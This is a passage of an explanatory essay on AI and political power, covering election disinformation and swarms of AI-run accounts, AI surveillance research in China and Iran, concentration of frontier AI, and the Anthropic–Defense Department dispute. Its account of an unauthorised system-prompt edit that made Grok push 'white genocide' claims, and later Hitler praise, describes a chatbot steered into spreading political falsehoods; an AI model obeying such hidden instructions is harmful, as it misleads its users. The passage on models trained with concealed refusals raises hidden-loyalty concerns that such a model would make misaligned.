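This explanation fits the record of 2024 and 2026 well. As Kapoor and Narayanan concede, it works best in polarised countries with close races, where both sides already give voters all the claims they want. It also applies more to who wins elections than to other kinds of damage. A false story that changes nobody's mind can still make an already convinced minority angrier, and a minority is enough for a riot or a campaign of threats.

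Simon and Altay add that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy. The Iranian operation is a partial counterexample, because it used invented reporters to borrow the credibility of real newspapers.

### Swarms of artificial people

Kapoor and Narayanan treat distribution as the bottleneck, since AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but no easier to spread. In the Science article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) describe how AI might also help spread them. A swarm is a large set of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, remember earlier exchanges and coordinate towards a shared goal. Older bots could be detected because they repeated the same text, whereas accounts in a swarm could each write differently, join existing communities and adjust to whatever gets a response.

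Such accounts could create a false impression of agreement. People judge what is normal or safe to say partly by what those around them seem to think. Someone who would ignore a stranger's claim might take it seriously if forty apparent neighbours agreed with it. If so, a swarm could create some of the demand that the sceptics take as given.

Documented cases fall well short of an effective swarm of AI-run accounts. In Ghana's 2024 election, investigators found 171 fake accounts created with ChatGPT that promoted one party and smeared the opposition leader, according to the University at Buffalo. The China-linked accounts of 2026 were numerous but had hardly any audience. However, an effective swarm would be much harder to detect than a famous deepfake, so the lack of documented swarms is weaker evidence that none has operated.

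### Voters who ask a chatbot

Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their midterm ballot. About two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, 7% of people used generative AI for political news. The surveys asked different questions, so they do not show how fast use has grown, but chatbots now reach far more people than the small minority who look for misinformation.

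The sceptics' argument is weaker when voters get information from chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate wants a correct answer and has no particular reason to doubt the one they get. Consultants have noticed the opportunity to influence these answers. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to influence them. The companies that own the chatbots can alter the answers more directly.

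Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections. But most of them could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had produced themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious clip is real may therefore get the wrong answer.

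### Doubt about genuine evidence

During the 2024 campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes because her plane showed no reflection of the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the crowd was real and the plane was angled away from it. This kind of doubt helps dishonest people dismiss real evidence. For example, a politician caught on film can claim that the footage was generated by AI. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

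Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They take this as evidence that the public is not gullible. The finding also suggests that warnings about deepfakes could make people even more suspicious of accurate reports. KPBS reported that about 61% of Americans worried that deepfakes had affected the midterms.

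The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* argues that AI misuse is eroding trust in elections over time. This is plausible, but politicians who call an election stolen also erode trust, and the two causes are hard to separate. A slow loss of trust in evidence would do more harm to a society's ability to correct its mistakes than a few swayed votes would.

False information can also do its worst damage outside elections. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, describes an Alan Turing Institute report on how people use AI after terror attacks and other crises to spread disinformation and incite violence. After such events, the public knows little and wants answers quickly.

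### Why laboratory and field results differ

In some experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In field experiments, political campaigns usually have almost no effect. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 study by Kalla and Broockman, who analysed 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. They found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In a later experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Another team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

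Part of the gap arises because voters outside a study can ignore a message, hear from the other side or return to their old views before polling day. The two kinds of research have also tested different things. The field experiments that Simon and Altay cite tested conventional advertising and canvassing, and the election monitors mostly counted fakes that people look at or read. A chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can answer each objection. The field results therefore give good reason to expect little effect from AI-made ads, but weaker reason to expect the same of AI conversation. Laboratory studies can also underestimate an effect if people pass on what they heard, as the recruits of Rwanda's hate radio seem to have done.

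Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose researchers randomly divide voters into two equal groups, show AI content to one and compare how the groups vote. If the electorate is evenly split, each group needs about 3.92 ÷ *d*² voters for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* in vote share at the usual 5% significance level.

| True shift in vote share | Voters needed in each group |
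|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.2 points | about 980,000 |

A shift of 0.2 points can decide a very close election, and an experiment with a few thousand voters would almost certainly miss it.

### No effect, or none detected?

No agreed method exists for measuring the impact of foreign influence operations, according to CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may become known only much later, partly because the people they target have reasons to keep quiet.

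A null result is evidence of no effect only if the study was large enough to detect a worrying effect. Platforms could run such studies by withholding AI-made political ads from a random sample of users and comparing their turnout with that of other users. A chatbot company could randomly send some users who ask about candidates to official sources, then survey both groups several months later about what they know and how they voted. Both experiments require the cooperation of companies that might find the results unwelcome.

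Researchers could also estimate how many fakes they are missing. Kapoor and Narayanan wonder whether WIRED's list of 78 cases left many out, and are partly reassured that another list, by the German Marshall Fund, has only 133. But two short lists might both be incomplete. It would be more useful to know how many cases appear on both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied here, the estimated total is

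(78 × 133) ÷ number of cases on both lists.

If the lists shared 70 cases, the estimated total would be about 148, and the researchers would have found nearly all of them. If the lists shared only 20, the total would be about 519, and the researchers would have missed most of them. The method assumes that the lists are independent and cover the same kinds of cases over the same period. These lists do not fully meet those conditions. Both probably rely on press reports, so they would tend to miss the same quiet operations, which would make the estimate too low.

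Later investigations may provide the most informative evidence about covert networks. If platforms and intelligence agencies discover AI-run accounts that held long conversations with large numbers of real voters in 2026, sceptics will have mistaken well-hidden networks for failed ones. The case for "no effect" will get stronger each time investigators instead find accounts that talk mainly to one another.

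## Observed effects of AI surveillance on authoritarian rule

Governments can also use AI surveillance to control people without changing their beliefs. East Germany's secret police had one collaborator, including part-time informers, for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region. By 2018 China had about 350 million surveillance cameras, or one for every four people, and software could pick out a face without an officer watching. Such systems may let a ruler control a population with far fewer helpers. Most of the statistical evidence comes from China, where researchers have obtained local records of police contracts, budgets and arrests.

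### How automated surveillance works

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match among faces on file. A match gives the police a name, which linked databases connect to an address, a household, a phone and a travel history. Software can then alert an officer whenever someone meets a condition the police have set.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), a local official in Sichuan describes how police use the Golden Shield Project, China's national system of police databases, to intercept travellers. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices scan people's identity cards. When someone whom the police have blacklisted for taking complaints to higher authorities books a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies their home police, who send officers to stop the journey. The police would once have needed an informer to learn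 of the plan and report it, but now the system detects the booking automatically and people are involved only in stopping the journey.

The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch analysed the platform's police phone app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or installing any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the camps, and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

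Xinjiang is weaker evidence that machines can replace police, because the platform there helped a very large workforce decide whom to detain. The regional government advertised roughly 90,000 police and security jobs in the year to mid-2017, and it sent officials to stay in Muslim families' homes and question them. Many of the app's rules were simple, such as checking on anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else.

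Iran has used surveillance to enforce its headscarf rule, which many women openly reject. In April 2023, the police announced that cameras would identify unveiled women. This followed months of protest over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf. According to police figures reported by Amnesty International, by mid-June the police had sent almost a million text warnings to women seen unveiled in cars, ordered more than 133,000 vehicles off the road temporarily and confiscated 2,000. In 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission described the use of drones, facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university and an app that let approved citizens report vehicles carrying unveiled women.

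A camera that reads number plates is enough to send a warning to a car's owner, so these figures do not show how much facial recognition contributed. They do show that punishment became easier, since a patrol that stops women one at a time could hardly have issued a million warnings in two months. However, many women continued to go out unveiled, and in December 2024 the government shelved a harsher veiling law.

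### Police purchases and protest in China

Cases like these cannot show how much unrest there would have been without the technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) estimated this by comparing Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. They drew records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that sorts news reports automatically. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 makers of facial recognition systems, and found about 28,000 by police and other security bodies.

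Police bought more of these systems after unrest. The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents a quarter, but a few had many more. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, about 18 incidents, was associated with roughly 0.7 more security contracts in the next quarter, or 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

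Unrest and purchases might rise together because fast-growing cities have both more protests and more money for technology. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people turn out on a given day but doesn't directly affect whether a police force wants new software. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather conditions, such as rain, thunder and visibility, that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted by the weather had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

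It is harder to find out whether the systems reduce protest, because police buy them where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more AI. With everything in standard deviations, their main estimate is

change in unrest ≈ 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × police AI already bought.

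| Police AI already bought | Extra unrest when the weather is one standard deviation more favourable to protest |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.69 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.46 |

Each additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the weather's original effect by about a quarter. Prefectures that had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras showed a larger reduction, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition systems bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run cities are simply calmer.

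The estimate is imprecise. With all the study's controls included, its standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 2% to 54%. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a police force owns is not random. A force that buys facial recognition after a protest may also detain organisers or pressure local newspapers, and the study could check only some of these other explanations, such as police hiring. The category of security contracts is also broad. It includes contracts with "smart city" offices, which buy some technology for purposes other than surveillance.

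Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the most direct evidence that AI has begun to replace some of the people a government relies on for control. The evidence concerns patrol officers, though, so it doesn't show that AI is replacing the commanders and soldiers whose refusal could stop a coup.

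The contracts also benefited the firms. Within two years of a first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49%. About half were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that the contracts give firms access to police data, which they can use to train other products. State spending on repression therefore increased innovation in this technology, whereas many economists have thought that dictatorship discourages innovation because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. However, the number of registered products is weak evidence of their quality.

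### Arrests in place of welfare

Fewer protests could mean that people are more frightened or that they have less to complain about. Xu's study gives a reason to expect more fear. He argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from moderates has to spend money on everyone, for example on clinics and pensions, to keep the moderates from joining a protest. Once surveillance identifies the likely organisers, arresting them is cheaper.

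To put invented numbers on this, suppose a county can prevent a protest with 10 million yuan of welfare spending. Alternatively, it can spend 2 million on arresting organisers, but if the police fail to find them, the protest goes ahead and costs the county 20 million. If *p* is the chance of finding the organisers, arrests are the cheaper policy when

2 + 20 × (1 − *p*) < 10, which means *p* > 0.6.

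The county builds clinics when *p* is below 60%, so a surveillance system that raises *p* from 50% to 70% changes the policy even if nobody's opinions have changed.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, which reached different places at different times. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase, mostly databases and identity checks, by 2005. Their counties then increased security spending by 3.6% to 11.6% more than other counties did, depending on the statistical method, while their welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county. The second phase added street cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, which almost doubled the average of 0.13 per county.

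The prefectures that finished early had won awards from the Ministry of Public Security for their work on the project, and their police forces may already have been more ambitious. Xu's main answer is that security spending in the two groups had followed similar paths until then. The prisoner figures come from lists compiled by human rights organisations, which miss many cases. Most of the technology was also simpler than today's AI. The gap in arrests had closed by 2017, either because the police had already jailed most of the active dissidents or because the rest had learned to hide.

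In Xu's study, total security spending rose, although each act of surveillance presumably became cheaper. A government that can find its opponents more easily has reason to pursue more of them. Spending on welfare was cut, which also hurt people with no interest in politics.

### Does AI tell rulers the truth?

The fear that keeps people from opposing a dictator also keeps them from telling him what is wrong. Citizens hide their opinions, and officials hide their failures, as they did before the Soviet and Chinese famines. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which this problem reinforces itself. A ruler who represses his opponents has more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and their worse advice leads him to make worse decisions.

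In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that machine learning can reinforce an authoritarian regime's prejudices, because the algorithms learn from records that reflect them. Suppose two districts contain equal numbers of dissidents, but the police have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more heavily. Software trained on the arrests sends 60% of the patrols to the first district, where the police then make 60% of the next year's arrests. Each year the new data seem to confirm the forecast, even though the districts have the same number of dissidents. Democracies make the same mistake, but the people harmed by it can protest, sue or talk to a newspaper.

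More data do not help if officials can manipulate what the data measure. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online disease-reporting system so that news of an outbreak would reach Beijing quickly. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the system and punished a doctor who had warned his colleagues. The government promoted its campaign against rural poverty as a success of big data, but some officials improved their figures by moving villagers into city apartments, where many became poor again.

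Other researchers think that digital tools solve more of the information problem than they create. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* surveys this work, including the argument that social media, like elections, give autocrats a more accurate picture of public opinion. Fear of the ruler does not affect what a camera records, and an official who denies that a protest took place cannot easily explain away footage of the crowd. Xu adds that a government can keep its arrests discreet so that people continue to say what they think where officials can monitor them.

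Each side seems right about a different kind of information. A face, a journey or a phone's location is hard to fake, so AI can help a regime find particular people. The regime will find it harder to learn from such data whether a policy is working, because people who know that the state is listening are careful about what they say. Local police may also share what they learn with Beijing only when it makes them look good.

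In the autumn of 2022, Farrell and colleagues criticised China's "zero-Covid" policy as an example of a government pursuing one crude number, the count of infections, despite the great harm this caused. That November, a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, the locked-down capital of Xinjiang and one of the most closely watched cities in the world. The first large protest took place there, and others followed in many parts of the country. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, though by then the virus was spreading too fast to contain anyway. Surveillance had not prevented the protests or led the government to change course sooner, but police used phone data to trace people who had taken part.

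### Language models as censors

Language models are extending automated control from recognizing faces to reading text. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese data set of 133,000 texts, prepared to train a language model to detect sensitive content. Conventional filters search for forbidden words, so people evade them with hints and jokes. The leaked examples included an old saying about monkeys that scatter when their tree falls, which mentions no politician but can easily refer to one. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it was ever used.

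The data set also contained complaints about rural poverty and about police who extort money from businesses. An honest central government would want to know about both. Farrell and colleagues mention earlier speculation that China was slow to delete such complaints because they helped the leadership see where local officials were failing. Censorship that removes criticism within seconds may protect the regime from embarrassment but also keep it from learning about problems early.

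Officials have also tried to use American models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help designing ways to monitor social media. One asked for a plan to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In February 2026 the company described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement whose notes referred to hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts used against critics abroad. These cases are better evidence of what users intended than of what they achieved, and the last suggests that such work still takes many people.

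### Exports and democracies

Governments can buy much of this technology from abroad. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition firms. A firm whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest was 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than one whose first contract there came from another public body, a large difference given that hardly any firms exported. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were particularly likely to import Chinese facial recognition, above all in years of domestic unrest.

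China has also bought surveillance technology from abroad. Chinese political prisoners have sued the American company Cisco, whose networking equipment formed part of the Golden Shield. A book excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly treats Xinjiang as one case of a worldwide turn to digital repression. Beraja and colleagues estimated that government purchases of surveillance technology reduced protest in China, but nobody has yet shown the same effect in countries that import the technology from China. A government that buys cameras may lack the linked databases and trained officers that make them useful.

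Democracies also use these tools. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in about half of advanced democracies. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and attributed 962 arrests to the scans. In 2025, US immigration agents began using a phone app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

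Courts, journalists and legislators can restrain such programmes. The US Congress limited the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, and European Union law now bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. But these restraints worked only after someone had exposed or challenged the practice, and a later government inherits any database its predecessor built. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's elected government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, and gave officials a simple program, which used no AI, for looking them up. The listed voters' earnings fell by about 5%.

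### Do the regimes last longer?

The studies of China give fairly good evidence that surveillance makes local control easier. They cannot show that surveillance makes the regime more durable, because every prefecture and county they compare belongs to the same regime. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. A ruler who faces fewer protests may still fall for another reason, such as an economic crisis that his advisers concealed.

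Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression have tended to last longer. But secure and wealthy governments can also afford more technology, so durability may lead to surveillance. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses a game-theoretic model to compare how much technology helps protesters with how much it helps a government that strikes first, and concludes that, under the model's assumptions, technology may well strengthen authoritarian control.

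There have been too few regime collapses to settle the question. Suppose 4% of autocracies without AI surveillance fall each year. A comparison would need the following amount of data for an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate among those that have it, at the usual 5% significance level:

| Yearly rate of collapse with AI surveillance | Country-years needed in each group | Years of waiting with 30 countries in each group |
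|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 5,300 | about 176 |
| 2% | about 1,140 | about 38 |

Even if AI surveillance halved authoritarian regimes' risk of collapse, researchers counting collapses since the late 2010s, when facial recognition became common, would not have clear evidence of the effect until the 2050s.

Individual cases mainly illustrate how surveillance fails. Iran's cameras and informers did not prevent protests from spreading across the country at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the government cut off the internet and its forces shot demonstrators. The government put the dead at more than 3,000, and human rights groups believed the number was higher. Surveillance is supposed to make such violence unnecessary by allowing targeted arrests. In Syria, whose government had spied on its citizens' digital communications for years, the army stopped fighting during a rebel offensive in late 2024,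 and the regime fell in less than two weeks. Both governments ultimately depended on armed men to stay in power, and only Iran's still had enough who would obey.

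## Who controls frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

A ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI would first need access to systems that could do their work. A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems. These companies compete hard but rely on the same few chip suppliers, and they have begun to decide who may use their systems' most dangerous functions.

### Money and chips

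Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, no company had ever raised more in a stock market listing. AI companies need such sums mainly for computing power. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for 2026.

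Davidson and colleagues cite a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the cost of developing a frontier system. At that rate, a developer that spends 1 billion dollars on one now would have to spend 39 billion to stay at the frontier four years later, which very few organisations could afford.

Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train frontier systems, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Because these companies are in different countries, none controls the whole chain, but each could delay everyone else. Ownership of AI companies also overlaps. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and rent it computing power, so counting rival AI companies overstates the number of independent owners.

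### Functions reserved for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected users a new model, Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. The company briefed senior US officials before anyone outside the company had access, and later extended access to government partners, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September OpenAI also limited access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Only a small group of testers got the full functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

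The safety case for such limits is strong. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software helps whoever uses it first, and an attacker needs only one flaw, while the hospital has to fix them all. If the software's maintainers get the model a few months early, they can repair the worst flaws before criminals find them. Davidson and colleagues recommended this order of release in their proposals for preventing coups.

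But the company that decides who gets the model also decides whose hospitals, banks and ministries are protected first. Its own staff can use capabilities that almost nobody else has, and outsiders have to trust its account of what the model can do. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. How much it matters depends largely on how soon other developers can match those capabilities.

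### A lead that keeps changing hands

So far, no company has led in AI ability for long enough to have a lasting monopoly. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single index, because models usually master any one test within one to three years. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

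However, Epoch counted models rather than companies, so its count includes times when a company replaced its own best model. Globaia, a group that charts the same index, counted 12 times that the lead passed from one company to another since GPT-4's release. Its index values differ from Epoch's, so the two counts are only roughly comparable. Both measure rivalry among companies already at the frontier, so they don't show that newcomers can reach it.

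Open-weight models are better evidence that power is spreading. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it, and no company can withdraw it. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Many come from Chinese companies, which also spreads AI capability across countries.

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" business. His conclusion may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The ECI, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero, so a 6% difference in scores does not mean that one model is 6% more capable.

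Equally capable models also do not give their owners equal power. Someone with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of an open-weight model than someone with a hundred, and so get far more work out of it. The index leaves out unreleased systems that companies use internally.

### When four months could be a long time

A four-month lag is short at today's pace, but it might not be if AI took over AI research. In Davidson's fast scenario, four months of research would produce as much progress as three years ordinarily do.

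Suppose the leading company automates its research and speeds up, while a rival continues at the ordinary pace until it reaches the same point and then speeds up equally. The distance between them, measured in months of ordinary progress, grows to

lag × speed of automated research.

| Speed of automated research | Rival seven weeks behind | Rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 months | 4 months |
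| 3 times faster | 5 months | 12 months |
| 9 times faster | 14 months | 36 months |

The rival in the bottom right corner is still only four months behind by the calendar, but the leader's systems are three years ahead, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of spring 2026. If the leader could use that advantage to break into its rivals' computers or win over a government within those four months, those rivals might never catch up.

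Several things could keep the gap smaller. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and rivals can study a released model or use it in their own research. Automated researchers would still be limited by the supply of chips for experiments, as human researchers are. Progress might also slow as the leader exhausted the easier discoveries, giving followers time to narrow the gap. To keep its advantage, however, a leader could stop releasing its best systems, which would make it harder for outsiders to copy them or to notice how far ahead the leader was. Epoch's index is therefore reassuring about today's market, but it does not rule out a sudden concentration later.

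### One edit to Grok

Companies can also influence the public through the products they sell. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, television and other unrelated subjects. xAI said on X the next day that the change was unauthorised, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's usual review.

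The edit changed the system prompt, which the company's software puts before every conversation and users normally do not see. Changing it takes minutes and requires no new training, yet it affects everyone who uses the chatbot. One person could make the edit while most of his colleagues were asleep, whereas a newspaper owner who wants a new political line has to find editors and reporters who will write it, and any of them may refuse or tell a competitor.

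xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers day and night. It did not name the person responsible. Musk had himself claimed that white South Africans faced genocide, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change. Outsiders have only the company's word for what happened.

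The new safeguards did not stop Grok from praising Hitler in public replies in July 2025. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. Publishing a prompt helps only if the company uses the published version, and it cannot reveal a bias that comes from training.

Users noticed the May edit because it produced absurd answers. They would probably have taken much longer to notice an edit that slightly changed only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa. The incident is good evidence of how easily one person can reach a mass audience through a chatbot, but nobody measured whether it changed anyone's opinion.

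### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two uses of AI that would especially help a would-be dictator. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited both. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars.

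In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security and lets the department bar it from the department's systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

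Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access too.

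The government's conduct cast doubt on how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In mid-April, seven weeks after Trump's order, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic evidently had some bargaining power because the government wanted its model.

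### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table draws on both decisions.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation the law covers | "an adversary" | "any person" |
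| Why the government acted, in the court's view | to punish Anthropic for its criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | designation unlawful | exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's power over its own product. Judge Rita Lin in California found that the two limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

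The majority in Washington focused on what Anthropic can do before delivery. The company trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. According to the California record, one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was a problem with the ordinary commercial version, which the company then worked to fix. But the majority thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

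Both descriptions can be correct, since a company that cannot alter a model after delivery could still train the next one to refuse. The department tests each new model before using it and would probably discover a crude refusal, but it might miss one that appeared only in rare circumstances. The customer's worry that the developer may have hidden something in the model resembles the worry about secret loyalties.

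Both rulings remain in force. An injunction from the California court still blocks the first designation, but the department can use the second to keep Anthropic out of its contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

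### Who should set the limits?

The department objected to letting a supplier decide what it may do, whether or not it wanted to do either of the forbidden things. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, which he said could be disastrous during an attack. Hegseth also argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

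Thayer (2026) puts the department's position more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether its product will work when needed.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that a surveillance system might collect more about Americans than its users intended. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

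The department may choose a different supplier, as Judge Lin said explicitly and nobody disputes. The harder question is whether it may also punish the one that refused. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. In its rehearing request, Anthropic called this "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

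Each side is right about the weakness of the other's preferred limit. "All lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the officials who want to use the AI are usually the first to interpret that law. A company's limit has no democratic authority, and the government can avoid it by buying elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Competition between AI companies makes monopoly less likely, but it also makes any one company's refusal less effective. Nixon likewise soon found an official who would carry out his order in 1973 after others refused. Congress could give Anthropic's two limits democratic authority and make them binding on every supplier by writing them into law.

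### What the existing checks can enforce

Developers have written some rules of their own. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, in which it instructs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

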